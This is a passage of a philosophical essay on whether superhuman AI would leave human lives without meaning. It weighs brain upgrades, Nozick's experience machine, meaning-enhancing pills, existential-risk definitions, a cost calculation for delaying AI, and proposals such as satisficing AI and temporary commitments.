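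Another risk is that chips can't support consciousness, in which case the fifth-year Ruth would discuss galaxies brilliantly and experience nothing. Schneider proposes testing this by replacing small areas of patients' brains with chips and asking whether any part of their experience has gone. That could reveal a faulty chip, but if the chip copied everything the old tissue did, the patient would presumably say she felt fine whether or not she felt anything. Nobody has even a partial test for whether the person is the same, because a replacement would have Ruth's memories and insist she was Ruth. Turner and Schneider therefore want clinics to tell customers about the philosophical dispute, as drug companies have to disclose side effects. They provisionally advise choosing biological enhancements over ones that replace brain tissue with chips.

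Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, tries to get the benefits without these dangers by spreading the upgrade over generations. No individual would become much cleverer than her own starting point, which doctors would measure from about the age of two. Each generation would receive its predecessors' improvements before birth or in infancy, when there is little identity to lose, and would then vote on whether to go further. This deals with most of Schneider's problem, but it offers very little to a fifty-year-old. It is also slow, and if machines kept improving while people waited for their grandchildren to grow up, the gap between humans and machines might widen with each generation.

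If a complete upgrade works and Ruth survives it, she will understand everything the machines understand. Her brother, if he is upgraded too, will be able to check why the city sent him across the river. They could object to a bad decision in terms the machines would have to answer. But nobody will need Ruth's astronomy any more than before, because adding one more mind as good as the machines' doesn't change the result. Kurzweil himself says that once people no longer have to compete for physical necessities, "our main struggle will be for purpose and meaning".

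### The experience machine

The other remedy changes how people feel about the machines' superiority without reducing it. Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is an extreme version. A customer floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, believing she is really writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years she comes out briefly to choose her experiences for the next two. Other people can plug in too, so she doesn't need to stay out to look after them.

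Nozick expected people to refuse. He thought they want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank isn't brave or kind or anything else. And they don't want to be confined to a reality that people have made. He also imagined a *transformation machine*, which would turn a person into whatever sort of person she wanted to be, and a *result machine*, which would produce any result she wanted in the world. Ruth's world already has something close to the result machine. Nozick was most disturbed that such machines would live people's lives for them.

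People tend to refuse to enter an experience machine, but experiments suggest this is partly because they prefer whatever they already have. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard told students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, and asked whether they would like to leave. If contact with reality mattered most to them, nearly all should have chosen to leave. But 46% of those told nothing about their real lives chose to stay, as did half of those told they were really rich artists in Monaco and 87% of those told they were really in a high-security prison. The groups were small, but Dan Weijers found something similar in 2014. When he asked people about a version of Nozick's original case, 84% wouldn't connect, but answers were almost evenly divided when the choice was for a stranger who had already spent half her life in the machine.

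These results weaken the argument that refusing the machine proves that reality matters. They don't show that only experience matters, since about half the students would have given up a familiar life for a real one they knew nothing about. They are also limited evidence about meaning, because someone might stay in the machine for comfort and still think her life in it is pointless.

### A pill for meaning

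A drug could make people feel that their lives have meaning without putting them in a tank. In 2018 Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that about three in ten people would use Nozick's experience machine, but just over half would take a pill that gave them similarly pleasant experiences. Nearly nine in ten would take a pill that improved how they functioned. People seem to object less when they can carry on with their lives. Brain implants can already change how people feel, so a crude form of this remedy is closer than Kurzweil's robots. Brennan reports that some patients who receive electrical stimulation for Parkinson's disease or obsessive-compulsive disorder develop new dispositions and wonder whether they or the device are responsible.

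Suppose Ruth takes a pill every morning and scores 7 out of 7 on the questionnaire. Whether her life has become more meaningful depends partly on how the pill works. If it only gives her a warm sense of significance, even a subjectivist may say that it hasn't, because she doesn't care about anything more than she did before. If the pill makes her care passionately about counting the tiles on her kitchen floor, she is like Taylor's Sisyphus after the gods' injection. A subjectivist like Taylor would say that her life has become meaningful, but an objectivist would disagree because counting tiles isn't worthwhile.

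On Wolf's hybrid view, the pill can make someone love a thing but can't make that thing worth loving. It therefore can't make tile-counting meaningful, but it could be very valuable to someone who feels nothing for things that are worth loving. A depressed mother may know that her daughter is wonderful and feel nothing when the child runs to meet her. If a drug lets her feel it, she regains the half of a meaningful life that she was missing. Ruth's case is in between. If she had stopped enjoying music and her friends because she couldn't stop thinking about the machines, a pill that restored the enjoyment would be more like treatment than deception.

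A pill that worked whatever happened would be worse, because people would feel that their lives were full of meaning even when something was wrong. Ruth might not notice that her brother had stopped visiting. A city could also find it easier to medicate its residents than to explain why it had closed their hospital, and the residents would be unlikely to complain. A drug that left Ruth able to feel lonely or cheated would be safer, although it couldn't guarantee a high score.

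### Forty-two for three hundred years

A remedy also has to last, perhaps for a very long time if the machines cure ageing. In a play by Karel Čapek, Elina Makropulos's father gives her an elixir of life, and she stops ageing at 42. Three hundred years later everything bores her, and she refuses another dose and dies. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973) the philosopher Bernard Williams argues that her boredom wasn't just bad luck. People have reason to go on living because of what he calls *categorical desires*, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up. Other desires, like wanting a decent dinner, matter only on the assumption that one will be alive. If Elina's character stays the same, everything that could happen to someone like her and mean something to her will eventually have happened. If her character keeps changing, she may never be bored, but it is unclear why she should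 now look forward to the pleasures of someone with quite different aims.

John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that many pleasures are repeatable. A person who climbs a mountain only to prove that she can may never want to do it again, but she can keep enjoying food, sex and music indefinitely if she spaces them out. If Ruth had 500 favourite books and reread ten a year, she would return to each one every fifty years, having forgotten most of it. This answers the worry about boredom fairly well, though the desire to reread a book isn't obviously the kind that gives someone a reason to stay alive.

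Other critics say that people form new categorical desires as they live. A woman who has finished bringing up her children may take up Arabic, and it can be worth doing at sixty even if she had no wish to at twenty. This seems the better reply, since Ruth's character could change gradually for centuries and she would still recognise herself from one year to the next. She may not care much about who she will be centuries from now, but few people in their twenties think hard about being eighty. Williams was also writing about living forever. A thousand years might be too short for anyone to run out of things to want, and someone who did could stop prolonging their life, as Elina did.

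The upgrade would prevent boredom by letting Ruth always move on to harder problems, though she might turn into someone she wouldn't recognise. The pill would let her stay as she was without ever minding the repetition. Williams anticipated this and thought that a person who is never bored may not be noticing enough. Ruth could come off the pill for a month every two years to look at her life without it, much as Nozick's customers do. If she was bored, she would have to work out whether she had seen something true about her life or was only missing the drug.

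## How much should the worry count in choices about the long-term future?

Ruth could stop taking her pill if it turned out to be a mistake, but a civilisation that arranged its affairs badly might find it much harder to change them. Some philosophers put permanent mistakes of this kind in the same category as human extinction. Whether a comfortable world without meaning belongs in that category depends on how much people would lose and whether they could get it back.

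### Would it be an existential catastrophe?

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The second half of the definition covers futures in which everybody survives. One of Bostrom's categories is *flawed realisation*, in which humanity develops nearly all the technology it could ever have but the result is dismally flawed and nobody can fix it. His example is a civilisation of machines that have replaced people but aren't conscious, so nobody is there to enjoy it.

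Ruth's world doesn't fit this category very well. Its people have friends, music and good health, so "dismal" seems too strong unless nearly everything good in a life depends on meaning. Bostrom evidently doesn't think it does, since eleven years later, in *Deep Utopia*, he argued that people with nothing useful to do might live better than anyone does now.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, meaning the good futures that are still open to it. A bad century doesn't count if people can recover from it. But Ord includes lasting dystopias that their inhabitants want, perhaps because they have failed to recognise some serious harm. So on his account, the contentment of everyone in Ruth's city wouldn't rule out an existential catastrophe.

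In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) asks whether to define existential catastrophe as a loss of potential or a loss of expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by how likely they are. Suppose people keep the legal right to take their government back from the machines, but there is only a 1% chance that they ever will. They still have their potential, because the better future remains possible, but they have lost 99% of the expected benefit of changing course. Expected value seems the better guide to a decision, since an option that people will almost certainly never take does them little good.

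Grey and Segerie count as an existential risk anything that permanently keeps civilisation from the technological, moral or cultural heights it might have reached. The machines Ruth describes would probably reach most of those heights. She objects that people wouldn't be the ones reaching them, and the definition leaves open whether that matters.

### How far short could a pleasant future fall?

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that people who care about the long term think too much about survival and too little about how good the future will be if humanity survives. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and the future will be only 10% as good as it could be if it does. Removing every threat to survival would add 2% of the value of the best achievable future (20% of 10%). Making the futures in which people survive as good as possible would add 72% (80%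 of 90%), which is 36 times as much. MacAskill says these figures are close to his own views. But improving the future may be much harder than ensuring survival, so he doesn't conclude that it should come first.

He and Fin Moorhouse defend the low figure of 10% in one of the essays. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy, free people live in peace among restored forests while science advances. They think even this world could lose most of its possible value through a single mistake that nobody there noticed. One example is a future full of "happiness machines", blissful beings who have no real autonomy and never grow. Someone who thinks a good life requires knowledge, friendship or achievement would say that this future had lost almost all its possible value.

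But if only feelings count, a world full of striving and achievement would waste resources that could have produced more bliss. MacAskill and Moorhouse say there is often no safe option that every reasonable moral view would accept. People who kept disease or drudgery to protect meaning would also be taking a moral risk.

The harm from losing meaning also depends on how meaning combines with the other factors that make a future valuable. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the future's value may be a product of several factors rather than a sum. They give six scores, five between 0.87 and 0.99 and one of 0.03. If the 0.03 were for meaning, averaging the scores would put the value of Ruth's world at 78% of the best future, while multiplying them would put it at about 2%.

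Multiplying makes sense for some factors. A galaxy full of brilliant machines that feel nothing may be worth nothing, however high its other scores. Multiplying makes less sense for meaning, because Ruth's Friday dinners don't lose 97% of their value when the world stops needing her astronomy. MacAskill and Moorhouse also say that someone whose life is going very well except for chronic pain might have wellbeing closer to an average person's than to that of the people with the best lives. That is a serious loss, but her life still has a good deal of value.

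MacAskill and Moorhouse's definition of value can be used to put a number on the loss from redundancy. They count a future as worth 95% of the best one if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 95% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction. So anyone who says redundancy would permanently take 5% off the value of the future is saying it would be as bad as a 5% risk of human extinction. Many people would find that absurd, and they should put the loss much lower. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that someone can think a gamble is better than a certainty and still think it wrong to gamble with other people's lives.

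A future can also have only a tiny fraction of the best one's value without being a bad place to live. Moorhouse seems to make this point in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, which warns against imagining such futures as barren or hollow. Today's world with all the pain removed might score just as low. Much of the gap comes from size, because a flourishing galaxy could contain billions of times as much value as a flourishing solar system. Ruth's world could therefore be a disaster by this measure just because it stayed small, though nobody in it had a pointless life.

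*Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, a review of the series, finds the central argument surprisingly robust but often too reliant on speculation about how the future will go. That warning is fair, particularly about meaning, because nobody knows whether the loss would be 50%, 5% or nothing.

### Meaning against early death

One argument for giving the worry little weight is that illness and death do more harm than feeling superfluous. A child who dies of malaria loses every purpose she might have had. Healthy people who feel superfluous still have their friends and their time, and many of them would adapt. They might also be able to reverse the loss. A town that misses running its own hospital can take over the job again, but the deaths of patients while the world waits for a cure are permanent.

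One argument for giving the worry more weight is that the loss could last a very long time. A way of organising society could last as long as civilisation does, whereas a disease stops killing people once somebody cures it. People might also fail to notice that anything was wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that in many past societies even the victims of slavery and other cruelties often didn't see them as wrong. They add that people could in future engineer their own preferences, and their children's, to be satisfied with "tragically mediocre" circumstances. People who no longer understood how their world worked would find it hard to discover such a problem. Well-meaning machines could warn them, but people would then be relying on the machines to notice it.

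A calculation with invented numbers shows how these considerations trade off. Suppose superhuman machines would end all deaths, roughly 60 million a year, and each person who dies loses 30 years of life. Delaying the machines by one year would then lose 1.8 billion years of life. Suppose the machines would also make life 5% less valuable for 8 billion people by removing some of its meaning. That is equivalent to losing 0.4 billion years of life every year.

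If a year's delay prevents that loss for good, it pays for itself after four and a half years. If the same loss just begins a year later, the delay saves 0.4 billion years of life and costs 1.8 billion, so it isn't worth it. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers:

| Assumption changed | Years until the delay pays for itself |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5 |
| The machines would prevent only a third of deaths | 1.5 |
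| The loss of value is 1% and not 5% | 22.5 |
| The delay has one chance in ten of preventing the loss | 45 |
| Each death costs 1,000 years, because the machines would also cure ageing | 150 |

Adaptation could change the answer. If the loss halved every three years as people got used to the new world, the total would never exceed about 1.73 billion years of life, so even a delay that worked perfectly would do slightly more harm than good. But this assumes that people lose nothing once they stop minding, which an objectivist about meaning would deny.

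The most important assumption is that the delay prevents anything. It would do so only if somebody used the year to design machines that leave people more to do, or to pass laws that let people take decisions back from the machines, and nobody knows how likely that is to work.

Adding up losses across people is also controversial. A 5% loss is about 18 days a year for each person. Some philosophers think that no number of people losing 18 days each could justify letting one person die. They would reject the delay whatever the total, at least unless each person's loss was large. Over an 80-year life, though, a 5% loss comes to four years, which is harder to dismiss.

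Counting distant generations makes the calculation unstable. If the loss would last a million years, a one-year delay is worthwhile even if it has only about one chance in 220,000 of preventing the loss. But a delay might also do permanent harm, for example by giving a more ruthless government time to build its own machines first. If that harm would be as large as the loss, and the delay has the same chance of causing it, the two effects cancel out. Nobody can estimate such small chances well enough to say which is larger.

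In practice, the risk of extinction would probably determine how fast to develop AI. If 8 billion people have 40 years left on average, extinction would take 320 billion years of life from them. A year's delay would make up for the 1.8 billion years of life it loses if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.6 of a percentage point, even if nobody cared about meaning. People who think a delay would make AI that much safer already have a good reason to want one. For those who don't, the worry about meaning would rarely be enough by itself to justify a delay. There is a stronger case for letting that worry affect how people build AI and what they let the machines do.

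### What developers and churches have said

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has discussed both the cures AI might bring and the loss of purpose. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* describes his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* as an optimistic account of how AI might cure diseases and end poverty. The essay also considered the meaning of work and life, as madplay notes in *Dario Amodei’s 《The Adolescence of Technology》*. Amodei argued that most people aren't the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind, and that meaning comes mostly from relationships rather than paid work.

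In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay mostly about dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that AI would "test who we are as a species". He discussed purpose only briefly, saying that society would have to stop tying people's self-worth to the economic value they produce, and that society might handle the change badly.

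His evidence that people don't mind being outdone comes from a world where plumbers still find customers even when other plumbers are better. He acknowledged this in the 2024 essay and answered that people also enjoy many things with no economic value. That is a good reason to think people could still enjoy themselves, but it doesn't show that they could do without being needed.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, was more cheerful in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025). He said a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many people now have fake jobs. He hoped the jobs of the far future would look even more fake to people today, and was sure they would feel important to the people doing them. If he is right, those people would score well on a questionnaire about felt meaning. For Susan Wolf, the jobs would be meaningful only if they were also worth doing.

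*Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican document of January 2025, says that a person's worth comes from being made in the image of God, so it doesn't depend on skills or achievements. But it also repeats an earlier papal warning that technology should not increasingly replace human work, because that would harm humanity. The church can therefore tell Ruth that she is worth as much as ever and still object to a world where her work isn't needed. Amodei's view offers her much the same comfort, but it doesn't include an objection to such a world.

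Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter on church teaching, to AI. According to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, an earlier Pope Leo's response to the condition of factory workers. The date suggests that he sees AI as a change on the scale of industrialisation. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the launch on 25 May. USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), a report from the American bishops' conference, quotes the claim that "every person is unique and irreplaceable". Ruth's brother would agree that she is irreplaceable as a sister, but she has already been replaced as an astronomer.

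Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University gave a secular reply in Revkin's *Facing Momentous Warnings, from AI to Climate, Find Meaning and Value*. He thinks there is a real chance that civilisation will burn out, and says he doesn't care. He rejects the encyclical's claim that people's relationship with God comes first, but agrees completely that people find meaning in their relationships with each other here and now. If they hold on to that, he says, the long-term future doesn't matter too much.

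This may be good advice for someone who can't sleep for worrying about AI, but it is less useful to someone deciding what to build. If relationships are what give life meaning, it matters whether people a century from now will still have them or will prefer the company of machines.

### What could people do about it?

Slowing AI down is the most obvious proposal. According to Klainerman, Amodei called for slower development of the most advanced models after an Anthropic researcher warned publicly about extinction, so the concern was danger rather than loss of meaning. Klainerman expects major advances in AI to keep requiring human ideas for the foreseeable future. If he is right, people have time to prepare without a slowdown. Even if he is wrong, a general slowdown would delay cancer research along with everything else. A city worried about incomprehensible government could refuse to let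 AI set its housing policy and still welcome a new drug.

O'Neill and colleagues would favour AI that works as a tool and increases people's autonomy over AI that acts by itself. They also want AI to "satisfice", or aim for a good enough result, instead of optimising. For example, Ruth's city could tell its machine to find five housing plans that would each get everyone a home within a year, and let the residents choose. They might end up with a slightly worse plan, but they would have chosen it themselves. This approach works better for government than for research, because an astronomer whose tool does all the astronomy is redundant even if it waits for her to press the button. The tool also has to offer real alternatives, and the residents would have little choice if four of the five plans were terrible.

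People could also reserve certain offices for human beings. This makes most sense where part of the point is that a person decides, as on a jury, and least sense in surgery, where a patient mainly wants to survive. Reserved offices can protect people's control over their government, but they can't give many people a purpose. If a country with 60 million adults filled a thousand seats in parliament by lottery every year, only one adult in a thousand would get a turn over 60 years. Giving every adult a single year in office during that time would take a million offices.

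Machines that teach could reach everybody. Bryna Kra blamed the obscurity of AI proofs on how companies train their models, and companies would have to change that training. Teaching wouldn't make Ruth's research useful again, but it would help her understand the galaxies and help residents notice if a policy had begun to go wrong.

Explaining the results to people need not take much computing power, but it would take some. If 5% of the computing power in a 20-year medical programme went to explanations, the programme might take about 21 years. By the earlier figures, that extra year would mean 1.8 billion years of life lost. It would be better to take the computing power from advertising. Companies might not do this voluntarily, because customers often want an answer more than an explanation. Klainerman also wants to protect the training of mathematicians, which matters because somebody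 has to be able to tell when a machine's explanation is wrong.

MacAskill mainly proposes that society not settle on a particular vision of the future yet. He wants it to reach what he calls *viatopia*, a state from which it can steer towards the best outcomes without knowing in advance what they are. In that state, the risk of extinction would be very low, people with different moral views could flourish, and they would make major decisions thoughtfully while many futures were still possible. One version is a *long reflection*, a period in which people think hard about what they value before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill also has a separate essay on viatopia from January 2026, listed on Forethought's publications page, *William MacAskill*.

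A long reflection could begin after the machines had cured malaria, so it needn't cause the deaths that a general delay would. People would postpone only the choices that are hard to reverse, such as giving machines permanent legal authority or designing children who never want independence. The reflection would also give people something to do that matters. MacAskill says that if there are no moral facts independent of what people think, the right answer may be what a person would prefer after ideal reflection. A machine might predict what Ruth would prefer, but the preference wouldn't be hers until she had thought it through.

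The machines could also spoil the reflection, because they would be far better than people at arguing. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that biased training of AI advisers could lead people to convenient conclusions. They also worry that a society too anxious about moral error would become meddling and afraid of risk. Somebody would also have to decide when to end the reflection.

A smaller version would be easier to start. MacAskill lists "explicitly temporary commitments" among the ways to keep options open. Ruth's city could hand its housing to the machine for ten years, ending the arrangement then unless residents voted to renew it. The vote would mean little if nobody remembered how to do the job, so officials could keep running a twentieth of the system themselves. If their methods house 9,700 families for every 10,000 that the machine would, the city would house about 15 fewer families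 a year but still have people who knew how to run the rest.
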